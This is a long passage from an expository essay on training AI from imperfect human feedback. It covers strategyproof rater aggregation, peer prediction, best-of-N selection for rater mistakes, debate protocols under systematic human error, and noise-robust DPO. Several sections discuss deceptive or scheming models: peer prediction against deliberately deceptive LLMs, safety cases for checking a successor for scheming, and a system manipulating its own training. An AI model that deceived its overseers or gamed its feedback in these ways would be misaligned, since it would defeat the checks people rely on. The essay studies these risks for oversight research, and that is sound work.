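1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each rater's comparisons, which gives an estimated weight for every feature.
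2. Draw a region around each rater's estimates that very probably contains the weights behind her reports. With d features and r comparisons, its size is about √(d/r).
3. Pick one point from each rater's region and take the median weight for each feature. Collect the medians that result from every possible choice of points.
4. Score each policy by the lowest value that any of these medians gives it. This is the pessimistic part, and it guards against policies that look good only because of estimation errors.
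5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Using the median removes the reward for exaggeration. Suppose five raters give length the weights −3, −2, −0.5, 1 and 2. The average and the median are both −0.5, so either rule favours short answers. If the rater with a weight of 1 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 1.3, which favours long answers, but the median is still −0.5. She could move the median only by reporting a number below −0.5, which would take it further from her true weight of 1.

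The method also assumes that the developer can set each feature independently of the others. The best policy then makes a feature as strong as possible if its median weight is positive and as weak as possible if the median is negative. Raters are in effect voting between two outcomes for each feature, so they have no reason to lie. Independence is a strong assumption, since a developer can't, for example, make answers both as short and as thorough as possible.

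If the developer knew every rater's reported weights exactly, honesty would always be the best strategy. Because the method has to estimate them, a rater can still gain a little by lying, but at most

C × κ × √(d/r),

where C is a constant and κ is large if her comparisons reveal little about some of the features. (I leave out logarithms.) Her comparisons have to cover everything a possible policy might do, because a lie could lead to policies very different from the best one. If raters are honest, the chosen policy falls short of the best average reward by at most

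C × √(d/N) + C × κ* × N × √(d/r),

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only.

Because of the factor N in the second term, the guarantee requires many comparisons per rater. With 200 raters, ten features and all the constants set to 1, getting this term down to 0.1 takes 40 million comparisons per rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that every method must lose about √(d/r) in the worst case. Getting that loss down to 0.1 would take only 1,000 comparisons per rater, which is still nearly seven times the 150 in the code-review example.

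The first term has a different problem. The proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, which is true if preferences are spread symmetrically but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters give length a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3. The average is 0.6, so long answers have the higher average reward. But the median of any large group is −1, so the method favours short answers, and recruiting more raters does not correct this.

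### Coalitions and honest mistakes

Strategyproofness concerns one rater who changes her answers while everybody else's stay fixed. Two raters who act together can still defeat a median. Suppose an AI model may promote product X, product Y, both or neither, and three raters have these weights:

| | Promoting X | Promoting Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Rater 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | −3 | −3 |

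Both medians are −1, so the model avoids promoting either product. If we score each feature 1 when the model promotes the product and −1 when it avoids it, this outcome is worth −1 to each of the first two raters and 6 to the third. Neither of the first two can improve on it alone. But if they trade votes, as politicians do, and both claim to like both products, both medians turn positive and the model promotes both. The first two raters then get 1 each and the third gets −6, so the total falls from 4 to −4.

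"Truthful" here also means only that raters report their own preferences. If reviewers can't see the simultaneous-save bug and sincerely prefer the tidy program that contains it, even a perfectly strategyproof method will train the model to write that program. The method targets the average preference, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this preference is well informed.

### When pooled feedback works like a vote

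Ordinary RLHF pools all the comparisons and fits one reward instead of estimating each rater's preferences separately. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) considers the case where preferences are again weighted sums of features, and the trained model chooses between pairs of answers like those in the training data, with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. It proves that the model's choices are then worth as much to each rater, on average, as those of a procedure that draws a random rater for every question and answers as she would.

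If raters always choose the answer they prefer, with no randomness, each comparison is a vote for one of two answers. A rater who lies about a pair can only make the model choose their less preferred answer more often, so RLHF is strategyproof in this deterministic limit.

Real raters are less consistent, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. In a pool of 100 raters, one who values A above B by a reward gap of 1 picks A 73% of the time, which adds 0.73 percentage points to the model's chance of choosing A. If she always picked A, she would add a full point. A rater with a gap of 5 already picks A 99.3% of the time, so she has almost nothing to gain by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the difference between RLHF and the strategyproof vote shrinks exponentially as raters' smallest reward gap grows. Exaggeration also does limited harm, because if every rater exaggerates,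 the outcome is the same as the strategyproof vote.

This result is compatible with the example of the five reviewers, who had no doubts about their choices and could still gain by lying, because the developer uses the reward differently in the two cases. The lying reviewer claimed that C and D were better than B, so a model that has to choose between B and C will pick C more often, which she doesn't want. If the developer uses the reward only to find the single best version, this part of the lie doesn't hurt her. The last stage of RLHF pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, so I expect ordinary RLHF to be easier to manipulate than the theorem suggests.

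If each rater is equally likely to be drawn for every question, the vote amounts to a random dictatorship, which Wojtowicz and colleagues proved can lose almost all of the achievable value. The worst case occurs when a small group has very strong preferences and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. They didn't find that pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (the last from 2,387 people), where the loss was limited.

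### The surprisingly popular answer

When a question has a right answer, a company can ask raters both to answer it and to predict how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) did this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Their rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes because it is the state's most famous city, while a minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec and colleagues model this with two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 people in 21 would say yes. In the real world, two thirds say yes. The model assumes that people know these figures but not which world they live in, and that before considering their own evidence they put the odds that Philadelphia is the capital at 7 to 5.

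Bayes' rule gives each voter's confidence and prediction:

- A yes voter is 2/3 confident that she is right. She expects the share of yes votes to be 2/3 × 95.2% + 1/3 × 66.7%, or 86%.
- A no voter is 5/6 confident that she is right. She expects it to be 1/6 × 95.2% + 5/6 × 66.7%, or 71%.

Since two thirds of people vote "yes", the average prediction for "yes" is 81%, which is higher than its actual share of 67%. "No" gets 33% of the votes against a predicted 19%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is also correct.

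Weighting votes by confidence wouldn't have helped. Prelec and colleagues constructed a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, where the votes and confidence levels are the same but the correct answer is "yes". No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right. Predictions of how others will vote can distinguish them. The model's average prediction for Columbia is 42% yes, and "yes" gets a larger share of the vote than that.

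The rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting on 490 real questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions (judged by dermatologists) and artwork prices. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split of answers, so their predictions gave the rule little information.

The rule can detect a systematic error if some raters see it and know that others don't. Suppose 20% of reviewers notice the simultaneous-save bug and predict that 80% of their colleagues will approve the change. The rest approve it and predict 95% approval. The average prediction is 92% approval, but only 80% approve, so rejection is the surprisingly popular verdict. If nobody notices the bug, the rule can't detect it. Prelec and colleagues' theorem guarantees only the best answer given the respondents' evidence.

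Manipulators can also exploit the predictions. If 13% of the reviewers approve the buggy change and predict 0% approval, they lower the average prediction to below 80%, and "approve" becomes surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues recommend paying people both for accurate predictions and for each answer, according to the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to its predicted share.

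### Paying for answers that predict other answers

That payment scheme belongs to a family known as peer prediction, which scores a person's answer by how well it helps to predict other people's answers. In a common version, the score for rater s, using rater t's answer as the target, is

log P(t's answer, given s's answer) − log P(t's answer).

An expert, either a person or a program, supplies the probabilities. The average score is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains that misreporting is a way of processing one's information, which cannot increase mutual information.

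Suppose half the code changes are buggy and every reviewer is right 90% of the time, independently. Two honest reviewers agree on 82% of changes. Agreement scores log(0.82/0.5), or 0.49, and disagreement scores log(0.18/0.5), or −1.02. If the expert assumes that everyone is honest and her colleagues really are, a reviewer can expect these average scores:

| What the reviewer does | Average score |
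|---|---|
| Reports her honest verdict | 0.22 |
| Approves everything, or answers at random | −0.26 |
| Reverses her verdict every time | −0.75 |

Honesty pays best, and the company never needed to know which changes were buggy.

However, the scheme can reward a reviewer who knows more than her colleagues for hiding a bug. If she recognises the simultaneous-save bug and expects the others to miss it, she will probably earn −1.02 for rejecting the change and 0.49 for approving it. Asking for predictions as well as verdicts avoids this, because she can then report both the bug and that she expects her colleagues to miss it.

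### What an equilibrium promises

Most peer-prediction theorems show that truth-telling is an equilibrium, meaning that each rater does best by telling the truth if she expects all the others to do so. They don't show that raters will reach this equilibrium. If everyone else answers by some other rule, a rater usually does best by following it too.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) showed how serious this is in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Students marking an essay can all see its length, formatting and grammatical errors without reading it properly. Suppose our reviewers agree to reject every change above a certain length, and half the changes are that long. They now agree 100% of the time. If the company estimates its probabilities from the reviewers' answers, each of them scores log(1/0.5), or 0.69, which is more than three times the reward for honest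 work, for almost no work. Gao and colleagues proved that a scheme that uses only the raters' reports, and doesn't know in advance how their information is distributed, cannot guarantee that truthful reporting is the best-paid equilibrium.

Raters can coordinate without communicating by basing their ratings on length or formatting, which are among the first things anyone notices. They could also coordinate by consulting the same chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) builds on peer prediction to deal with crowd workers who cheat with language models.

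*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes one proposed remedy, which also pays careful raters for predicting the signals that take little effort to get. It assumes that careful raters can see everything the careless ones see. Gao and colleagues prefer a simpler scheme. With a small probability, the company pays the rater for agreeing with a trusted check, and otherwise it pays her a fixed amount. She then does best by being honest, whatever the other raters do. They proved that this scheme needs fewer checks than any applicable peer-prediction scheme they knew of would need to make truth-telling the best-paid equilibrium.

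There is little evidence from human participants. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 schemes and concluded that the evidence for them was too sparse and weak to recommend their use yet, mainly because most are too complicated to explain to participants.

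Lehmann also points out that these schemes assume respondents don't care how their answers are used. Strategyproof RLHF assumes the opposite, that raters care only about that. If honesty earns a reviewer an extra dollar per change but a contractor offers her five dollars per approval, she will approve.

### Peer prediction with language models

The most extensive recent test used AI models in place of human raters. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen had several language models answer the same question, while a separate and usually much smaller model acted as the expert. For each pair of answers, the expert calculated the probability of one with and without the other as input, and the difference gave the score in the formula above. The models ranged from 135 million to 405 billion parameters, and the 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects. The researchers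 used the correct answers only to check the results.

In the training experiment, they first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to favour the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly worked less well.

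A weak expert was often an advantage. A model that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the other model's answer. A misleading answer then does more damage to the expert's prediction and gets a lower score.

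Results varied by pairing. The honest version outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions with a 360-million-parameter expert and a 3-billion-parameter participant, on 53% when Mistral 7B was both expert and participant, and on 44% with one other pairing. The method's performance also varied by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

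Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward for participants. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, but the theorem assumes that each participant has a single private answer and the same background beliefs as everyone else, so it leaves out signals that take little effort to observe, such as length. A second theorem relaxes the assumption of shared beliefs and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts with varied views. Neither theorem covers collusion.

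The experiments did include larger shares of deceivers. With four participants and Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceptive models scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models usually still scored higher against two deceivers, but results were mixed against three. The deceptive models had only been instructed to deceive and had no way to coordinate, whereas human raters can talk to one another and agree on whichever answers earn the most.

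## Theory when outputs are selected for the rater's mistakes

The theorems so far assume that the outputs raters judge are fixed. Training changes those outputs, because a developer keeps whatever scores well, and some outputs score well only because raters misjudge them. Yudkowsky's argument about shared human errors depends on this effect.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 versions of a code change, none of them excellent, and the company uses the one its reviewers rate highest. If the reviewers wrongly rate 1% of such versions as excellent, the chance that the company uses a wrongly rated version is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Choosing from 100 versions instead of one raises this risk from 1% to 63%, even though the reviewers are equally accurate in both cases.

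Truly excellent versions reduce the risk because they can also get the top rating. The table shows how often the company picks a mistake when it chooses at random among the top-rated versions.

| Share of versions that are truly excellent | 1 version | 10 versions | 100 versions | Unlimited versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
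| 10% | 1% | 6.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Selection does the most harm on hard tasks, where excellent work is rare. A second opinion helps if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, since a fresh reviewer will usually reject a version that a tired colleague overrated. But if the version scored well because no reviewer can see a bug in how it handles simultaneous saves, the second reviewer will overrate it too.

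Selection also weakens any guarantee that allows a share ε of items to be wrong. Suppose the company's 10,000 changes are 100 versions for each of 100 tasks, and a theorem guarantees that at most 1% of the verdicts are wrong, which allows 100 wrong verdicts. If these are spread at random, about 63 tasks contain at least one, and if colluders choose where they fall, every task can contain one. To ensure that at most one task contains a wrong verdict, the company needs a tolerance of 0.01%. With two judgements per rater, Meister and Valiant's fast algorithm would then require about 160,000 trusted checks, 16 times the number of changes.

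Zeng and Shen's guarantee covers new items only if they come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't cover the outputs of a system that has learned to produce whatever the rule approves.

### More samples, worse answers

A small average error in the reward model does not prevent this. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the error by squaring the gap between an output's predicted and true quality, then averaging over the system's outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model that gives full marks to a worthless output 1% of the time, and is otherwise perfect, has an average squared error of 0.01. They proved that in the worst case, any method that picks outputs with the reward model's help falls short of a good policy by at least

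¼ × √(C × average squared error),

where C is large if the system rarely produces the outputs that the good policy would choose. If it produces them one time in 100, C is 100 and the loss is at least 0.25. The reason is simple. If only 1% of outputs deserve full marks and 1% of the marks may be wrong, every full mark could be a mistake.

Picking the top-scoring output can do worse than this limit requires, and taking more samples eventually makes the result worse. Huang and colleagues' method avoids this decline by penalising large increases in any output's probability compared with the original system. It does about as well as the limit allows, but no method can do better without a more accurate reward model.

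Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the decline as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). The mean therefore matters most when n is small, and the spread matters most when n is large. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at about

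n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) ).

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, the highest wrong score matches the highest right score at about 3,000 samples. At 1.4, this happens at about 23 samples. Accuracy then falls towards zero as the number of samples grows.

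Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in real scores. They used six reward models and 2,878 pairs of an AI model and a mathematics or programming problem, with 10,000 answers for each pair. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so a reward model can still fail when it is used to select the top-scoring answer from many. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 25% of the labels were noise, about the rate at which people disagree in real preference data. Choosing from more than 16 samples made the results worse.

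Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to also skew the errors in AI-written research toward those that reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would. Their example is an AI agent that writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Reviewers have little practice at spotting such mistakes and will miss more of them if they have to review a lot of work quickly.

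### An opponent who may overwrite answers

Debate is a method for supervising systems whose work people can't check directly. One AI system argues for a claim and another argues against it. They split the claim into smaller ones, follow only one of these at each step, and stop at a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The aim is to get the verdict people would reach by judging every branch of the argument, while having them judge only one.

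Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate in 2018, points out that systematic human bias can lead people to the wrong verdict even if they judge every branch of an argument. Debate is a faster way to reach the same verdict, so it would not correct the error. His example is organisations that plan to use such methods for automated safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

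*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained this way. The argument allows the system to be wrong on a share ε of questions. Because nobody knows where those errors fall, the sketch treats them as if a hostile and highly capable system had chosen them. If an AI agent takes 10,000 actions and ε is 1%, the developer has to show that no 100 bad actions could together cause a disaster. This is possible only where the stakes of each action are low. The sketch has no established way to limit systematic human errors, and it ranks good human judgements among its hardest requirements.

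*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes designing the debate to tolerate such errors. The post models people as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings the theory ignores, and assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Alice defends the claim and Bob opposes it. Bob may mark any set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, and overwrite the oracle's answer to a marked question whenever the debate needs it.

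If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of overwrites Bob could choose. A false claim can't win, because Bob can mark exactly the questions that people actually get wrong and put in the right answers.

For example, suppose people may face 100 equally common questions and ε is 2%, so Bob can overwrite two answers. Alice correctly claims that a code change never loses data.

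- **One answer.** Alice's whole argument is that an engineer, asked whether two simultaneous saves can lose data, says no. Bob overwrites that answer and wins, even though the engineer was right.
- **Five answers.** Alice offers five different reasons to think the data is safe, such as the way the database locks a record and the result of a stress test, and the majority decides. If people confirm all five, Bob can overturn two, and Alice still wins by three to two.
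- **Nine answers.** People may themselves be wrong about two of the reasons. With five reasons, two mistakes and two overwrites would leave Alice with one. With nine, they leave her with five against four, and she wins.

A true claim may thus have to survive twice the assumed error rate, once for people's mistakes and once for Bob's overwrites.

Suppose the change does lose data, and only four of the nine reasons are sound. If people wrongly accept two more, Alice leads by six to three, but Bob corrects both mistakes and wins by five to four. If instead all nine reasons are unsound and one blind spot makes people accept seven of them, Bob can correct only two of these mistakes, and the false claim wins by five to four. People are then wrong on 7% of the questions, not the assumed 2%. Extra reasons protect the verdict only if the same blind spot doesn't affect most of them.

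### Checking only part of an argument

Arguments with redundant support are also easier to check. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation robust if changing up to a share ε of the human answers it uses never changes its result. To defend a false result, an AI system must then misreport more than a share ε of those answers. Checking 1/ε randomly chosen answers finds a false report about 63% of the time, and checking three times as many finds one 95% of the time. The developer needs no second debater, because an interactive proof, a technique from cryptography, verifies the steps between the answers and the result.

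If the result depends on every answer being right, every answer has to be checked. Chen and colleagues suggest making fragile tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods can remove independent errors but not systematic ones.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule to debate that makes fragile arguments lose. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into parts and states an answer for each. Her opponent, Bob, can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Otherwise he picks one part, and the debate continues on that part.

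In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice reports that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts as support. Even without knowing which reports are false, Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one of the supporting papers at random. If she instead reports that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false report is enough to change the result, and a random check finds it only one time in 50. Similarly, one false part is enough to break an argument that needs all n of its parts to be true, and a random check finds it only one time in n.

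The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each part of the argument gets a weight, so that any set of parts whose errors could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total for all the parts is ρ. It is 4 when Alice reports two thirds and 50 when she reports 50 out of 99. If Bob picks parts with probability proportional to these weights, he finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ at each step and at least 1/ρ^d over d steps.

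With ρ = 4 and three steps, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, catch it with 95% probability. If each step had 99 parts, judging every end point would take 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues also proved that when an argument's best breakdown has sensitivity ρ at each of its d steps, any protocol that uses people only as a source of answers, whatever its debate format, needs on the order of ρ^d judgements.

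These proofs treat people's answers as the truth, but the same calculation shows how much human error an argument can tolerate. With ρ = 4 at each of three steps, mistakes can reverse the conclusion only if they affect at least 1/64 (1.6%) of the end points, weighted by how often Bob would reach them. With five steps, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Long arguments therefore need either very accurate people or much more redundancy at each step.

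### Questions that people never normally face

An error rate depends on which questions we count. The post on systematic errors distinguishes between a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally get, and the induced distribution, which is the questions trained debaters put to them. Suppose 1% of ordinary questions are about simultaneous saves, and people get all of those wrong and the rest right. If a debater learns that it wins by raising such questions and steers half of its debates towards them, people will be wrong in half of the debates. The debater has selected for their mistakes, just as the company did when it picked the top-rated version.

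The choice also determines how much power Bob has. If the limit on his marks refers to normal questions, he can mark every question about simultaneous saves, because together they make up only 1% of normal questions. Then no claim that relies on them can win, whether it is true or false. If the limit refers to the debaters' questions, he can mark only one in fifty of the questions that people get wrong. A developer can always observe which questions the debaters ask, but she may not know the natural distribution. Whichever she uses, she is still assuming that people have a low error rate.

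Bob's set of marked questions would usually be too large to write down. The post therefore uses a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, made after the debaters have learned the claim. Cliff decides whether to mark each question put to him, and the developer resets him after each one so that he treats questions consistently. To enforce the limit, she draws a random sample of normal questions and counts how many Cliff marks. If he marks none out of 300, she can be 95% confident that he would mark less than 1% of all normal questions.

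But Cliff has to work out which questions to mark before Alice has shown how she will argue, which could be very hard for a large argument. The post considers letting him add marks as the debate proceeds, but different branches can contain overlapping questions, so there is no obvious way to divide his allowance between them. The sampling check also requires a reliable supply of normal questions. If Bob has limited computing power, he can only guard against patterns of error that he can describe efficiently, and the post offers no proof for that case.

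### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could measure ε without the true answers. Irving conceded in reply that it is hard to know the right distribution of questions, which is needed to compare ordinary answers with those of expert teams. He also conceded that tuning ε to what the system can tolerate "isn't amazing". The comparison also misses any error that the expert teams share, so it can show that ε is too low but not that it is high enough.

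Dai also asked which claims could survive such an opponent, and suspected that few would. He imagined replacing people with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about whether one particular program stops, Bob can mark that program and every other program whose behaviour bears on the question, since together they are a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

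Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply did not address it. The problem it raises seems serious for specialised claims. Questions about how databases handle simultaneous saves surely make up less than 1% of the questions people are asked, so Bob could overwrite every human answer on the subject. A developer could prevent this by counting only questions about databases, but she would then have to assume that people are right about 99% of those, which is a much stronger assumption than that they are right about 99% of all questions.

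Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single ε ignores what we know about human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or flattered, and a manipulator can choose the direction of the mistake. The post leaves errors with a known location to other methods, so a developer could use those methods to remove the predictable errors and keep ε for the rest.

### Evidence that fails together

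All these protocols assume that a question can eventually be split into parts that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this for the research they most want to supervise, which asks whether a new AI system is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal). One part of that question might be how much we can learn about the new system from an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model. Experts disagree about such questions, but the protocols assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in safety research.

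Combining the answers is also difficult. In one example, an AI agent has written ten research papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that the successor initially seems as likely to be scheming as honest, and that each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the successor is honest and a 20% chance if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring results would put the odds against scheming at 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case each result has an 80% chance of being reassuring whether or not the successor is scheming. The odds are then only about 10 to 1, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would not improve them, just as adding more correlated raters soon stops helping.

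A developer who knew about the shared theory could make this correction herself, but Bowkis and colleagues expect many shared assumptions to go unnoticed. AI agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, and their human reviewers share biases too. A group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. This dependence can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at once.

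They conclude that no existing protocol combines such evidence satisfactorily. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but it requires trusting the agent that picks them. Another suggestion is to have an agent condense the research into a few new studies, scored by how well a separate agent can predict the original conclusions from them. But if the original conclusions share a mistake, studies that score well will reproduce it.

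Shared assumptions can also defeat the rule against fragile arguments. Ten papers that support a claim can look like a robust majority even if they all depend on one theory. The real argument is then "the theory is right, and most of the papers support the claim", so a single error about the theory can reverse the conclusion. The rule catches this only if someone notices that the theory belongs in the argument. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one such fragile point. The proofs for prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol for the same class of problems as Li and colleagues' version, assume that everyone knows where those points are. UK AISI considers this unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

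## Experiments that corrupt the feedback

Researchers who want to know how false feedback affects training usually create the errors themselves. They take a dataset of comparisons and swap the winner and loser in a known share γ of them. They then train one model in the ordinary way and others with methods meant to tolerate errors. They compare the models by counting how often each agrees with unaltered test comparisons, or by asking a strong AI model to judge the trained models' answers.

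This design provides a list of the false labels, which nobody has with real feedback. But it treats every original label as true. Suppose 70% of raters preferred the tidy program with the simultaneous-save bug. A model that learns to prefer that program then does well on the test, and reversing a label that favors it counts as adding an error when it actually removes one.

### Undoing random flips

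In the simplest experiments, chance alone decides which comparisons to reverse. Let T be a comparison's loss under its true label and F its loss under the false one. The developer doesn't know which label she has, but she can calculate the loss for the recorded label and for its opposite. On average over the random flips,

recorded loss = (1 − γ) × T + γ × F

reversed loss = γ × T + (1 − γ) × F.

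Multiply the first line by 1 − γ and the second by γ, then subtract. F cancels, and (1 − 2γ) × T remains. So the developer can train on

corrected loss = ((1 − γ) × recorded loss − γ × reversed loss) / (1 − 2γ),

which on average equals the loss on the true labels.

In the earlier example, randomly flipping 30% of the records cut the better answer's share of wins from 90% to 66%. The corrected loss leads to an estimate of (w − γ) / (1 − 2γ), where w is the recorded share and γ is the flip rate. Here that is 0.36 / 0.4, which equals the original 90%.

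The price is a noisier estimate. The table assumes 100 comparisons of the same two answers and a true preference of 90%.

| Flipped share γ | Weight on recorded label | Weight on reversed label | Expected recorded share | Standard error of corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 3 points |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 74% | 7 points |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 58% | 25 points |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 54% | 50 points |
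| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 50.8% | 250 points |

When γ is near one half, the correction subtracts two large numbers that almost cancel, so small random variations in the data dominate the result. Training can already fail at γ = 0.4. If 60 or more of the 100 records favour the better answer, which happens more than a third of the time, the estimate reaches 100% or more. The loss then has no minimum, and training can keep lowering it by widening the reward gap without limit. A wrong guess about γ can cause the same failure. If the true rate is 30% and the developer assumes 40%, the estimate is 0.26 / 0.2, or 130%.

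The correction also strengthens wrong majorities, because it multiplies every majority's distance from one half by 1 / (1 − 2γ). If 70% of the records favour the program with the simultaneous-save bug, correcting for a 20% flip rate raises that figure to 83%. At best, the correction recovers what raters believed before the random flips.

### Tests of the corrected loss

Most experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the policy without a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward as λ × log(the policy's probability of the answer / the starting model's probability of it) and puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss.

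*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced the corrected loss for this method and proved that, for a simple class of policies, the error grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2γ). The developer therefore needs 1 / (1 − 2γ)² times as many comparisons as with clean data, which is 25 times as many when 40% of comparisons are flipped and 2,500 times as many when 49% are. The proof requires the starting model's answers to vary along every feature that matters, because the policy can't learn about a feature from comparisons between answers that never differ on it.

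In their main experiment, a small language model (GPT-2 Large) learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. An automatic sentiment classifier acted as the rater, and the researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. With 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88 out of 1, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the scores were 0.78 without the correction, 0.94 with it and 0.99 on clean labels. Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds the loss for the flipped label, whereas the correction subtracts it. Smoothing makes the model less confident but leaves the bias in place, and with DPO it scored 0.83, below the 0.88 of ordinary DPO.

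Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, tested the correction on human comparisons of chatbot replies (the HH dataset) and of summaries (TL;DR). They also proposed a loss that puts the possibility of a flip inside the probability:

−log( (1 − γ) × σ(gap) + γ × σ(−gap) ),

where the gap is the recorded winner's reward minus the loser's. Suppose the model is confident that a label is wrong, with a gap of −5. The ordinary loss then pushes it towards the label with 99% of the maximum force. With γ = 0.2, the new loss pushes with only 2%, so the model can disregard labels that contradict everything else it has learned.

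The table shows how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The model was Llama 3.2 3B.

| Training loss | HH, 0% flipped | HH, 40% flipped | TL;DR, 0% flipped | TL;DR, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| Corrected loss from 2024 | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Flip inside the probability | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

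Both remedies clearly help against random flips, but they also gain about 14 points on TL;DR without any added flips. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters' own mistakes could explain this, but changing the loss may also improve training for reasons unrelated to errors. The gain also depends on where the developer applies the correction. In separate reward models built on the same Llama model, the 2024 correction raised the average win rate only from 75.5% to 75.7%, while the new loss reached 79.4%.

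Nobody knows the true γ of a real dataset, but Wang and colleagues proved that overestimating it does no harm with their loss. The proof assumes that everyone would always choose the same answer if nobody made errors. If raters really are split 70 to 30 on a matter of taste, overestimating γ exaggerates the majority.

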